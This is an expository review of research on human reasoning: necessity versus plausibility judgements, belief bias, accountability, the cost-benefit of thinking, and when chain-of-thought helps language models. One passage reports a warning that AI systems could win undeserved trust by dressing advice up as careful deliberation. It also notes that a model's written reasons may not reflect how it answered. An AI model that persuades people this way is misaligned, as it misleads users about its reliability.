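In *Two Kinds of Reasoning* (2001), Lance Rips asked some people whether each conclusion followed necessarily and others whether it was plausible. One type of argument was valid but described an odd course of events, such as "Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, so Jill rolls in the mud." Another was invalid but described what normally happens, such as "Jill rolls in the mud, so Jill rolls in the mud and gets dirty." People judging necessity accepted the valid type more often, and people judging plausibility accepted the invalid type more often.

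This reversal is a problem for the simplest theory, in which everyone judges arguments on a single scale of strength and a demand for necessity only raises the strength required. On that theory, the stronger argument should do better in both groups. Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, suggested that the theory might still hold, because people judging plausibility may have used what they know about mud, in effect adding a premise that the other group left out. To prevent this, they replaced the events with letters, as in "Jill does D and Jill does R, so Jill does D". Forty Warwick undergraduates judged whether eight such arguments were valid, and another 40 judged whether they were strong. A second experiment, with 48 people in each group, used animals and fruits with unnamed properties, as in "All birds have property C, so all robins have property C".

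Heit and Rotello analysed the answers with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose the strengths of valid and invalid arguments form two bell curves of equal width, and people accept any argument above some bar. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of valid arguments that people accept, F is the share of invalid ones, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. People who accept 84% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones have a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. If they lower the bar by one standard deviation, they accept 98% and 50%, and d′ is still 2.

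In the first experiment, however, d′ averaged 1.68 for people judging necessity and 0.93 for people judging plausibility. In the second, the averages were 1.69 and 0.78. The table shows the share of arguments that each group accepted. The last column shows how many valid arguments the plausibility group would have accepted if it had only used a lower standard, one that matched the number of invalid arguments it accepted.

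| Experiment | Valid, judged for necessity | Invalid, judged for necessity | Valid, judged for plausibility | Invalid, judged for plausibility | Valid, if only the bar had moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 89% | 22% | 93% | 55% | 98% |
| Animals and fruits | 92% | 24% | 88% | 57% | 99% |

A lower bar would explain the large change in how many invalid arguments people accept. The case for a further effect depends on the 5 and 11 percentage points by which the plausibility group fell short on valid arguments, and a few careless answers could account for much of that. The prediction also assumes that the curves are equally wide, but participants' confidence ratings suggested that they are not.

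Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, describe a later experiment in which time pressure made people's judgements of necessity more like judgements of plausibility. Their judgements became less sensitive to validity and more influenced by how similar the things in the premises and conclusion were. The researchers favour a model in which people combine two kinds of information, roughly whether an argument is logically correct and whether it fits what they associate with its subject, and give more weight to logic when judging necessity. But the researchers say it would be premature to call the debate settled.

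### One scale or two?

Lassiter and Goodman (2012) argued in *How many kinds of reasoning?* that the difference comes from the meaning of the words. They asked 507 Americans, recruited online, to agree or disagree with conclusions such as "It is plausible that horses have enzyme X". The task was the same for everyone except that "plausible" could be replaced with "necessary", "possible", "likely", "probable" or "certain". Participants accepted 94% of valid and 82% of invalid arguments with "plausible", and 82% of valid and 41% of invalid arguments with "necessary". As in the earlier experiments, d′ was higher for "necessary" (1.15) than for "plausible" (0.63).

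Their model has one scale, the probability p of the conclusion given the premises. The chance that a person agrees is

p^α × (1 − ε) + ε/2

where α depends on the word and ε is the share of answers that people give at random. They estimated ε at 0.12. If α is 1 for a conclusion with no such word in it, then it is 1.38 for "necessary" and 0.24 for "plausible". Take an invalid argument with a strength of 0.5 and a valid one with a strength of 0.9. The formula predicts that people will accept them 40% and 82% of the time with "necessary", and 81% and 92% of the time with "plausible", which is close to what participants did. A demanding word pulls middling arguments down a long way and strong ones only a little, so d′ changes even though there is only one scale.

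Lassiter and Goodman found that most of the variation the model did not explain was noise. The model does not account for Rips's reversal, which did not appear in Lassiter and Goodman's experiment or in Heit and Rotello's.

In *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018) compared a family of models on three data sets, including a database of earlier studies. They rejected every model with two dimensions. The only testable model that fitted all three data sets had a single dimension of argument strength and separate thresholds for necessity and plausibility.

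In *The dimensionality of reasoning*, Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two kinds of judgement by giving some participants a memory load and, in one experiment, less time to decide. They also varied how believable the conclusions were. Validity had more effect on judgements of necessity, and believability had more effect on judgements of plausibility, as a two-process theory predicts. The researchers then used state-trace analysis to test whether two groups ranked the conditions of an experiment in the same order. If a single scale underlies both kinds of judgement, a type of argument that ranks above another in one group should never rank reliably below it in the other. But a single scale was enough to account for the results of all three experiments.

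Other evidence also complicates the pairing of deduction with Type 2 processing and induction with Type 1. Feeney's *How many processes underlie category-based induction?* found that people with higher cognitive ability were more sensitive to the amount and variety of evidence in inductive arguments, so judging plausibility is not purely intuitive. In *Partially dissociative role of the left inferior frontal gyrus*, weak electrical stimulation of a frontal brain area that psychologists associate with working memory affected only induction, whereas the pairing would suggest an effect only on deduction.

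The single-scale theorists make the stronger case about people's judgements, but people may still reach those judgements in different ways. Someone who searches for a counterexample may place an argument at the same point on the scale as someone who judges it by how it sounds.

### Believable conclusions

Belief bias is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, as with the invalid argument about cigarettes that most of Evans's participants accepted. It can persist even when people are told to judge whether the conclusion necessarily follows. If no healthy people are unhappy and some astronauts are unhappy, it follows that some astronauts are not healthy, which sounds wrong. It does not follow that some healthy people are not astronauts, though this is obviously true. In 2005 Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes gave people arguments like these, either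 with a ten-second limit or with no limit. Under the limit, believability had more effect on which arguments people accepted, and validity had less.

In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) found the same link between speed and belief among people who chose their own pace. Those who relied most on belief answered quickly. All participants had the same task, so being asked for a logical judgement evidently did not make everyone stop and think.

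Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, questioned whether the time-limit experiment is evidence for two types of thinking. People with and without the limit accepted the four kinds of argument in very nearly the same order, with valid, believable ones first and invalid, unbelievable ones last. They ran 16 tests of this kind on experiments that Evans and Stanovich had cited as evidence for two types of processing. Most of the original papers did not report how much individual answers varied, so Stephens and colleagues tried three assumed figures. With the most favourable figure, six of the 16 tests indicated more than one underlying variable, and with the other two, none did. Failing to find a second variable doesn't show that there isn't one, especially with averages taken from old papers. Their analysis also doesn't challenge the finding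 that hurried people are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

Whether people believe a conclusion may mostly change where they set the bar for accepting it. In the example with a d′ of 2, lowering the bar shrank the gap between acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments from 68 percentage points to 48, although people were just as good at telling the arguments apart. Researchers who compare only percentages could mistake this for poorer reasoning. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) pooled earlier studies and found that believable conclusions did not, on average, make people worse at recognizing validity, although this varied between individuals.

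Better instructions help somewhat. Ghasemi and colleagues describe research by Evans in which telling people to consider logical necessity did not reduce their biases. A fuller explanation of how the arguments work, with more stress on necessity, reduced belief bias but did not remove it. Lessons using Venn diagrams have also improved accuracy. People apparently need to know what a proof requires, as well as that one is expected. Even then, *When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that the average may combine people who judge by validity with people who judge by belief.

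### Answering to other people

Outside the laboratory, people seldom have to prove that a conclusion follows necessarily, and more often have to justify a decision to a boss, a customer or a court. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock had people read the evidence in a criminal case, with the incriminating evidence first for some and last for others. People who were not told they would have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first, and so did those who were told only after reading. The order made no difference to those who were told beforehand.

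Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, take more interest in how people decide than in what they decide, and have a legitimate reason to ask. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift towards its view, which saves them the trouble of thinking, and when they have already committed to a position, they tend to look for reasons to keep it.

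Many ordinary requests for reasons don't meet these conditions. If a manager has made a preference plain and asks for a justification after the decision, people are likely to agree with the manager or defend what they decided. Even when accountability works, it can only bring out reasoning that people are capable of. Being watched by an expert will not help someone choose the right tray of marbles if they have never learned to compare ratios.

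In 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed the argumentative theory, which holds that people evolved the ability to reason so that they could persuade others and judge others' arguments. If so, people should be one-sided when they produce reasons but demanding when they evaluate somebody else's. The best evidence comes from Wason's four-card problem, which about one person in ten solves alone. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, around three-quarters of small groups solved it after discussion. In a 2016 study, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues asked people to justify their answers to reasoning problems, and later showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer.

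These results support the claim that people examine other people's reasons more strictly than their own. They are weak evidence about why reasoning evolved, since people could also be lazier about their own conclusions if reasoning had evolved for planning or for solving problems alone. Belief bias is also hard for the theory to explain. If people accepted believable conclusions because they were busy arguing for them, the most biased people should answer slowly, but Stupple and colleagues found that they answered quickly. This suggests that they had not started to reason.

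### Reasons for an answer already chosen

When people do deliberate, they may only be defending their first answer. Suppose Wason's rule had said that any card with an A does *not* have a 3 on its back. The right cards to turn over would then be A and 3, because an A with a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose those cards for both this rule and the original, probably because the rule mentions them. In 1975, Wason and Evans gave the same people both kinds of rule. Those who chose correctly on the rule with "not" explained that they were trying to prove it false. On the rule without "not", they often made the same choice, which was now wrong, and explained that they were trying to prove the rule true. The following year, Evans and Wason told each person that one of several sets of cards was the solution. People confidently justified whichever set they had been given.

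Those explanations came after the choice, so they don't show what people were thinking beforehand. In 1996, Evans addressed this by asking people to point a computer mouse at whichever card they were considering. They spent most of their time on the cards they went on to select and little on the others. We would expect this if people picked the cards on a quick impression and spent the remaining time finding reasons for them.

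Using the two-response method, Bago and De Neys (2020) also questioned the idea that deliberation mainly corrects first answers. People given time to think mostly repeat the answer they gave under pressure. That alone is weak evidence of rationalization, because they may have looked for support for the answer, checked it fairly, or not thought about it again. Looking for support can be useful when the first answer was right, since a mathematician with a correct hunch still needs a proof. Writing the proof may also reveal that a hunch was wrong. The worrying case is someone who defends a wrong answer with bad reasons, as in Meyer's bat-and-ball experiment. The reasons a language model writes out also may not show how it reached its answer.

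### What a demand for proof changes

The clearest effect of requiring proof is that people judge arguments by a stricter standard. In Heit and Rotello's experiments, people accepted more than half of the invalid arguments when asked whether the conclusion was plausible, but less than a quarter when asked whether it was necessary.

It is harder to establish whether people also think more, because few researchers have timed the two kinds of judgement directly. In *Reasoning with differing tasks and response formats*, Cruz de Echeverría Loebell and Knauff (2013) asked 32 German students either whether a conclusion followed necessarily or how probable it was. The students took longer over the probability question, but only because it used a 101-point scale, which is slower to click on than two boxes. After the researchers subtracted the time each student needed to use the scale, the necessity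 question took longer. Students answering the probability question also seemed to ignore whether the conclusion followed from the premises, so they had less to work out. But yes-or-no answers were slower even for single statements with no argument, so part of the difference came from the answer format. Together with the effects of deadlines, this suggests that judging necessity properly takes extra thought, which only some people give it.

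Nothing here implies that proof needs a separate kind of thinking. Asking people to prove or justify a conclusion also doesn't reliably make them deliberate, because they can respond by requiring stronger evidence, agreeing with the audience or defending an answer they already have. Tetlock's study of jurors suggests that timing matters a great deal. Having to justify their conclusions made the jurors weigh the evidence more evenly only if they were told before they had formed an impression.

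## Whether more thinking is worth its cost

Jurors who expect to justify a verdict have a reason to think harder, but thinking takes time and effort that they could spend on something else. According to several theories, people deliberate when they expect the benefits to outweigh that time and effort. Unlike theories based on unfamiliarity or doubt, these also imply how much people *should* think, which researchers can compare with how much they actually think.

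### The value of a minute's thought

The rule comes from artificial intelligence. In *Principles of metareasoning*, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991) asked how a program with limited time should choose what to compute. They treated each computation as an action, which the program should take only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Metareasoning is their name for reasoning about which computations to do. Psychologists use the word more broadly for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

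For a question with one right answer, the rule is to think if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

where p₀ is the chance of being right without further thought, p₁ is the chance after thinking, V is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and C is the cost of thinking. Suppose a minute's thought raises accuracy from 70% to 90% and costs one unit. The gain is 0.2 × V, so thinking pays only if a right answer is worth more than five units.

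| Accuracy now | Accuracy after a minute | A minute costing one unit pays if a right answer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | more than 5 |
| 70% | 75% | more than 20 |
| 98% | 99% | more than 100 |
| 50% | 50% | no amount is enough |

The last row could describe someone guessing the result of a coin toss, who is completely unsure but can't improve their guess by thinking. In De Neys's model, deliberation starts when uncertainty passes a threshold, so this person should deliberate. Under the cost-benefit rule, they should guess at once.

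Thinking raises accuracy only by changing answers. If 70 of 100 answers are right, and a minute's thought corrects 24 of the wrong ones and spoils 4 of the right ones, 90 end up right. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, writes that computing is pointless when the gain isn't worth the time or when the result can't make a difference.

### How much effort, and of what kind

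People can also choose how hard to think. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that people weigh three things: the payoff they expect from controlling their thinking, how much control they need to get it, and how much that effort costs them. Control here means overriding habits and directing attention to the task. For each possible kind and amount of control,

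expected value of control = Σ (probability of each outcome × its value) − cost of the effort

and people should choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing. Answering at once gives 70% accuracy at no cost, moderate effort gives 90% at a cost of 1, and intense effort gives 94% at a cost of 2. The totals are 7, 8 and 7.4, so moderate effort is best. If a right answer is worth 30, the totals are 21, 26 and 26.2, and intense effort narrowly wins.

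The theory implies that a large reward should not motivate people if their effort has little effect on whether they get it. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* and found that people exerted more control when the reward was larger and when control made more difference to the outcome. Recordings of electrical brain activity also showed separate effects of these two factors.

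Higher stakes don't necessarily make people slower. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* cites evidence that people tend to speed up when rewarded for good performance, and to answer slowly and accurately when penalized for poor performance. This is another reason not to treat response time as a simple measure of effort.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to whole strategies. They ask which strategy would work best for a mind with limited time and working memory, whereas classical theories of rationality have people maximize their expected benefit however much computation that takes. Their standard comes from computer science, where a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better. A strategy that sometimes gives wrong answers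 can meet this standard if avoiding the errors would take too much time or working memory. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, similarly define the best planning strategy as the one that maximizes the expected value of the resulting plan minus a penalty for every mental operation used to make it.

A theorist could make almost any behaviour look rational under these theories by choosing the right cost of effort. If someone wrongly answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, the theorist could say that checking the answer wasn't worth the effort. To test such a theory, researchers need to measure the costs and benefits of thinking separately from how long people think.

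### Thinking time in online chess

Chess lets researchers measure both how much thinking improves a move and how much the time matters, because computers can judge moves better than any person and a player who runs out of time loses. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess.

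To estimate how much a player would gain by thinking, they compared two versions of the chess program Stockfish, one looking a single move deep and one looking 15 deep. The benefit of computation is

ΔU = U(move chosen by the deep search) − U(move chosen by the shallow search)

where U is the chance of winning after the move, as judged by the deep search. In one position the shallow search recommends using the queen to take a pawn, which lets the opponent sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. The deep search finds a queen move that prevents the attack, so thinking is worth a great deal. When both searches choose the same move, ΔU is zero.

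Players thought longer in positions where thinking helped more. When ΔU rose from 0 to 0.4 (a gain of 40 percentage points in the chance of winning), they took about 0.67 seconds longer in games with 60 seconds per player and 6.7 seconds longer in games with 600, both about 1% of the starting time. The relationship was weak, with correlations within a game mostly between about 0.1 and 0.2. Stronger players adjusted their time to the benefit somewhat more.

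Players can't know ΔU in advance, because they would have to find the best move first. The researchers therefore also calculated an expected benefit of thinking. They treated the true value of each candidate move as uncertain, with a bell curve centred on the shallow estimate, and averaged the gain from thinking over the possible values. The expected benefit is high when the curves for several moves overlap, since any of them might turn out best. It predicted thinking times better than ΔU did. Players took longer when it was high, even if their first choice turned out to be the best move. The calculation still assumes players know something they don't, because the deep search determines how wide each curve is.

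The researchers also worked out how thinking time should grow with its benefit. If every second costs the same, four times the benefit justifies four times as much thought. If the cost of t seconds is a·t², the longest time that a benefit B justifies is √(B/a), so four times the benefit justifies only twice as much thought. Players' thinking times followed a curve of the second kind, rising more and more slowly as the benefit grew.

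They then measured the real cost of time from the results of the games. Let W(T, U) be the share of players who went on to win from a position of strength U with T seconds left. Spending t seconds to improve the position by B is worthwhile if

W(T − t, U + B) ≥ W(T, U)

The cost of time rose faster and faster as players used more of it, and it was higher when they had less left. Thinking times calculated using this cost had the same curved shape as the players' actual times, and both were longer in longer games. This is good evidence for a cost-benefit account because the researchers estimated the cost without using data on how long players thought.

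It is weaker evidence that players use their time optimally. A player following the rule would speed up as the clock ran down, but real players were slowest in the middle of the game. Memorized openings probably explain the fast start. Russek and colleagues also acknowledge that people generally take longer when they have more options or a harder choice, which could produce a similar curve even if players never weighed whether more thinking was worthwhile.

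### A month's income for a right answer

If people think too little because they have little to gain, large payments should make them more careful. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. A correct answer could earn them either a standard bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) or one of 13,000 shillings ($130), more than a typical participant's monthly income. The researchers randomly assigned one of the two bonuses to each session.

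The tasks included the Cognitive Reflection Test, Wason's four-card problem and two base-rate problems. In one base-rate problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, a test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. Participants had to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so the chance is 8/103, or roughly 8%. Most people's estimates are far too high.

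| Task | Time per question, standard bonus | Extra time, large bonus | Correct, standard bonus | Change, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 s | 56 s | 38% | +10 points |
| Base rates, given as percentages | 303 s | 142 s | 11% | −3 points |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people | 369 s | 191 s | 25% | +8 points |
| Four cards, abstract rule | 175 s | 52 s | 19% | −5 points |
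| Four cards, everyday rule | 106 s | 29 s | 59% | +3 points |

Overall, the large bonus made people take about 40% longer to respond, but only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The standard bonus hardly changed response times compared with no bonus. A group of 68 researchers and students had predicted that performance would improve by about 25% from no bonus to the standard bonus, and by another 25% from the standard bonus to the large one.

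A sixth task tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. When that number was 10 higher, estimates were about 5 higher, whichever bonus was offered. Enke and colleagues point out that this contradicts a 2018 model by Lieder and others, in which people use limited time rationally and should therefore be less affected by the number when more money is at stake.

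It is less clear whether the results contradict the cost-benefit rule itself. Enke and colleagues found that each extra minute spent on a problem was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy. They suggest that most of these problems require the right perspective, which people don't find by trying harder. Someone who has never learned to combine a base rate with a test result gains little from another minute, so stopping may be sensible. The Cognitive Reflection Test is the exception because its tempting answers are easy to check.

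Yet even one percentage point was worth a lot to these students. The experimenters paid for one of two questions, chosen at random, so a right answer was worth $65 on average, and raising the chance of one by a percentage point was worth 65 cents. Someone who earns $120 in a 160-hour month makes little more than one cent a minute. If an extra minute really added a point and lost time were the only drawback, the students should have kept going far longer than they did. Nobody used the full 100 minutes allowed. Perhaps the students found the effort very unpleasant, were already sure of their answers, or believed that more thinking would not help. Enke and colleagues mention all three possibilities but can't distinguish between them. The gain of one point per minute is also only a correlation, and another minute may not help someone who is stuck.

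### Knowing when to stop

People must also decide when to stop thinking, usually without knowing how much another minute would help. Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson's 2017 framework describes the signals they use. Richardson and Ball (2024), in *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, explain that it separates reasoning from two accompanying processes, monitoring and control. Monitoring produces a changing sense of how well things are going, including the feeling of rightness about a first answer and confidence while working. Control uses that sense to allocate attention and decide what to do next. People tend to carry on with their approach when they feel confident, and otherwise may switch to another, ask for help or give up.

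In older theories, people keep working on a problem until their confidence reaches a fixed target. In Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, the target falls the longer they work. As Ackerman and Morsanyi describe the model, people also have a time limit for each problem, after which they are reluctant to continue.

Suppose someone starts out wanting to be 90% sure of an answer, lowers this standard by 10 percentage points a minute, and stops after five minutes at most. If they are 92% sure of their first answer, they give it immediately. If they start at 40% and gain 5 points a minute, they stop after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, when their confidence and their standard meet at about 57%. With a fixed standard of 90% and no time limit, they would have worked for ten minutes. If their confidence stays at 20%, they reach the time limit and may prefer to say that they don't know.

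This would explain why people tend to be least confident in the answers that took them longest. Another explanation is fluency, since an answer may feel less right simply because it came slowly. Both explanations could be true.

Lowering the standard can be a sensible way to limit time and effort. After several minutes without progress, a person has some reason to think that the problem is beyond them and that another minute will add little. But the cost-benefit rule depends on what the next minute will add, not on how many minutes have passed. Someone who has just noticed a promising approach should continue even if they have spent a long time on the problem.

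Stopping rules based on confidence work badly when confidence is misplaced. Ball and Richardson report experiments by André Mata in which people were about as confident in their wrong answers to Cognitive Reflection Test problems as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions. Someone who is 98% sure of 10 cents, the common wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, will think that checking can raise their chance of being right by at most two percentage points, though a few seconds of addition could show the error. If the effort required equals one unit of value, checking will seem worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than 50.

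Michał Białek has suggested that people sometimes reason better in a foreign language because they are less sensitive to the feelings that make a first answer seem right, and so reflect more on problems with tempting wrong answers. Ball and Richardson note that the evidence for this is still limited.

### How to estimate the gain without thinking

Applying the rule raises a version of the switch problem, because a person needs to know how much thinking will help before doing it. If estimating that takes thought, they must also decide whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that decision is worth thinking about, and so on without end.

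The usual reply is that people don't make the calculation. Russek and colleagues say only that players behave roughly as if they had weighed whether more thinking was worthwhile, and leave open how they do it. Lieder and Griffiths proposed in 2017 that people may learn from experience to predict the value of thinking from features of the problem. Stockfish does something similar when it evaluates a position with a neural network before searching further. A chess player who has often lost games by moving quickly with an exposed king may learn to slow down whenever the king is exposed, without calculating whether it is worthwhile.

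Brain researchers have also proposed learning mechanisms of this kind. Shenhav and colleagues linked the weighing of costs and benefits to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, describe a model based on learning from reward, but note that researchers still disagree about what the region does. Evidence from models of behaviour can mislead. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes the evidence for one proposed way people control their decisions, but accepts that people adjust how certain they must be before they choose.

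Learning ends the regress, since using a learned estimate takes almost no thought. It could also reconcile the cost-benefit rule with the other theories. People may learn to predict that thinking will be worthwhile from features such as an unfamiliar question, a weak first answer or a conflict between two answers.

A weakness of this reply is that the estimates are only as good as the experience behind them. Chess players find out whether they won and can review their mistakes. Stronger players use their time more wisely, which is consistent with learning, although people who are naturally good at managing time may simply become stronger players. Most people get little feedback on questions like the bat-and-ball problem, which also resembles easy sums that rarely need checking. Learned estimates will therefore tend to be wrong on the problems that psychologists design to mislead people.

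Estimating the value of one step at a time causes a different error. Someone working out 17 × 24 gains nothing from the first step, 17 × 20 = 340, until they add 17 × 4 = 68. If they asked whether each step alone would improve their answer, they might never begin. They need to estimate the value of the whole calculation, which is easier if they have done similar ones before.

### Why slow thinkers impress people

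If two people are equally accurate, the faster one gets the same benefit in less time, but people tend to rate the slower one more highly. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies, 11 of them with human participants. Participants read short descriptions of people solving complex reasoning problems, either by following their intuition with little time or effort, or by reflecting deeply. Some descriptions also included whether the person's accuracy was very high or very low. Participants rated how good the person was at reasoning and, in most studies, how smart they were and whether to follow their advice.

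Participants rated the reflective person above the intuitive one in every condition, including when both scored 95% or both scored 5%. The preference was strongest when the description didn't mention accuracy. It also appeared in France and India, and when a reworded description said that the intuitive person did not *need* to spend much time.

In one study, participants could win £1 by betting on which of four people would solve a problem. The experimenters had invented the four people and paid every participant the bonus. Of the participants, 76.8% bet on the accurate, reflective person and 21.6% on the accurate, intuitive one. Among those who had just ranked the intuitive person as more intelligent, only 46.4% bet on that person.

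The bet may have been reasonable. The descriptions in that study gave accuracy as "very high" without a number, so participants could reasonably guess that the reflective person was a little more accurate. They also didn't have to wait for the answer, so the extra time didn't affect them. Even with identical past scores, a careful person might cope better with an unfamiliar problem. The ratings of intelligence are harder to explain this way, since solving a hard problem quickly could equally be a sign of ability.

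The preference seems to need little deliberation. It persisted when participants had about six seconds to rate each person while remembering a pattern of crosses. In the most demanding version, where the description didn't mention accuracy, the gap was 1.89 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.80 with unlimited time. De Neys and Raoelison expect the preference to disappear for trivial questions, such as 5 + 5, where a slow answer suggests difficulty, and for personal ones, such as whether you love someone.

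Two older language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, gave similar ratings, on average differing from people's by 0.62 and 0.44 points. De Neys and Raoelison think the models probably learned the preference from human writing. They also warn that people and AI systems could win undeserved trust by presenting their advice as the product of careful thought. A long explanation may persuade people that an answer was worth waiting for even when the extra thinking did not improve it.

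## When step-by-step reasoning helps or harms language models

Researchers can test directly whether extra thinking improves a language model's answers by giving the same model the same question with and without a chain of thought. The chain of thought helps greatly on some tasks, makes no difference on many others and lowers accuracy on a few. Theoretical work on how these models compute explains the gains better than the losses.

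### Why written steps add computing power

Each layer of a network can do many operations in parallel, but an operation that depends on another's result needs a later layer. The fixed number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations a model can do in sequence in one forward pass. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, argue that a chain of thought helps because each written token adds another pass, which allows a longer sequence of dependent operations.

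Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups in a row, and someone rearranges the cups three times:

| A cup in position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle A moves it to | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Shuffle B moves it to | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Shuffle C moves it to | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The ball goes from 2 to 5, then to 1, then back to 5. A model that writes "5, 1, 5" has to look up only one entry for each token. It could follow a thousand shuffles the same way by writing a thousand tokens.

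A model that must answer immediately can save layers by combining shuffles in pairs. A followed by B, for example, moves a cup from position 2 to position 1. While the network combines A and B, it can also combine the next two shuffles, then combine the results. Eight shuffles take three rounds of this and a thousand take ten, but a long enough list will still need more layers than the network has. Li and colleagues trained small networks on a problem of this kind. Without written steps, the networks needed a great many layers or failed, while networks that wrote out the steps needed only a few. But a single layer was enough to tell whether even a long list of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, because the order of the digits doesn't matter and the network can count all the 1s at once.

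*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems behind this idea. Transformers are the networks that nearly all language models use. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, using gates for "and", "or", "not" and "most of these are 1". An idealized transformer that may write a chain whose length grows as a power of the input's length n, such as n², can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including following the cups.

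In this theory, very short chains add no computational power. If the chain grows only as fast as the logarithm of the input length n, the model stays inside TC⁰, because a parallel machine could check every possible chain at once instead of writing one. A chain of ten 0s and 1s, for example, has only 1,024 possibilities.

Theorists strongly suspect that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of polynomial-time problems, but nobody has proved it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) therefore treats the theorems as evidence, not proof, that a single pass can't determine from a list of links whether two points in a graph are connected. The theorems also describe what a model could compute with ideal weights, which training may never find. They concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas many real questions are short enough that a large model has more layers than it needs.

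### Where a chain of thought raises accuracy

If this account is right, written steps should help most when later steps depend on exact intermediate results. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found roughly this pattern. They screened 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared answers with and without a chain of thought, making 1,218 comparisons in all. On average, a chain of thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

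They then ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 sets of questions. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, by up to 66.9 points, but hardly raised them on common sense or reading comprehension. One common-sense question asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer, a waterfall, requires no calculation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

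Another experiment separated planning from calculation by having models first turn each maths problem into a short computer program. When the models then answered immediately, they got only a small part of the benefit of a full chain of thought. They did much better when they worked through the program in writing, and better still when a computer ran it. So the chain of thought helped mainly by keeping track of calculations, which ordinary software does more reliably.

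That was the evidence in 2024, for models that mostly reasoned because a prompt told them to. The most surprising finding about the reasoning models released since then is that reasoning helps them recall simple facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked 2,000 factual questions of three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, without letting them search the web. Reasoning improved accuracy, and it often had a larger effect on the chance of getting at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts, nearly doubling it in some cases. About 90% of the questions in one of the two sets involved a single fact. Questions labelled as more complex didn't benefit more than simple ones, though there were too few of them to rule out a difference.

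To find out why, the researchers replaced one model's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The repeated words can't carry a result from one step to the next, because they are the same whatever the network has computed. They probably help by giving each layer more positions to work in, which adds parallel computation but not serial steps.

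Real reasoning helped more than filler, largely because it mentioned related facts. Giving the model a list of the facts from its reasoning, without any that gave away the answer, recovered most of the gain even with reasoning switched off. The paper compares this effect to the spread of activation in human memory, where thinking of one thing brings related things to mind. But when the reasoning contained invented facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

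Reasoning models may not make full use of reasoning to recall facts by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding an instruction to think step by step raised one reasoning model's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia questions. The same instruction made three models worse at maths, where they presumably already reasoned as well as they could.

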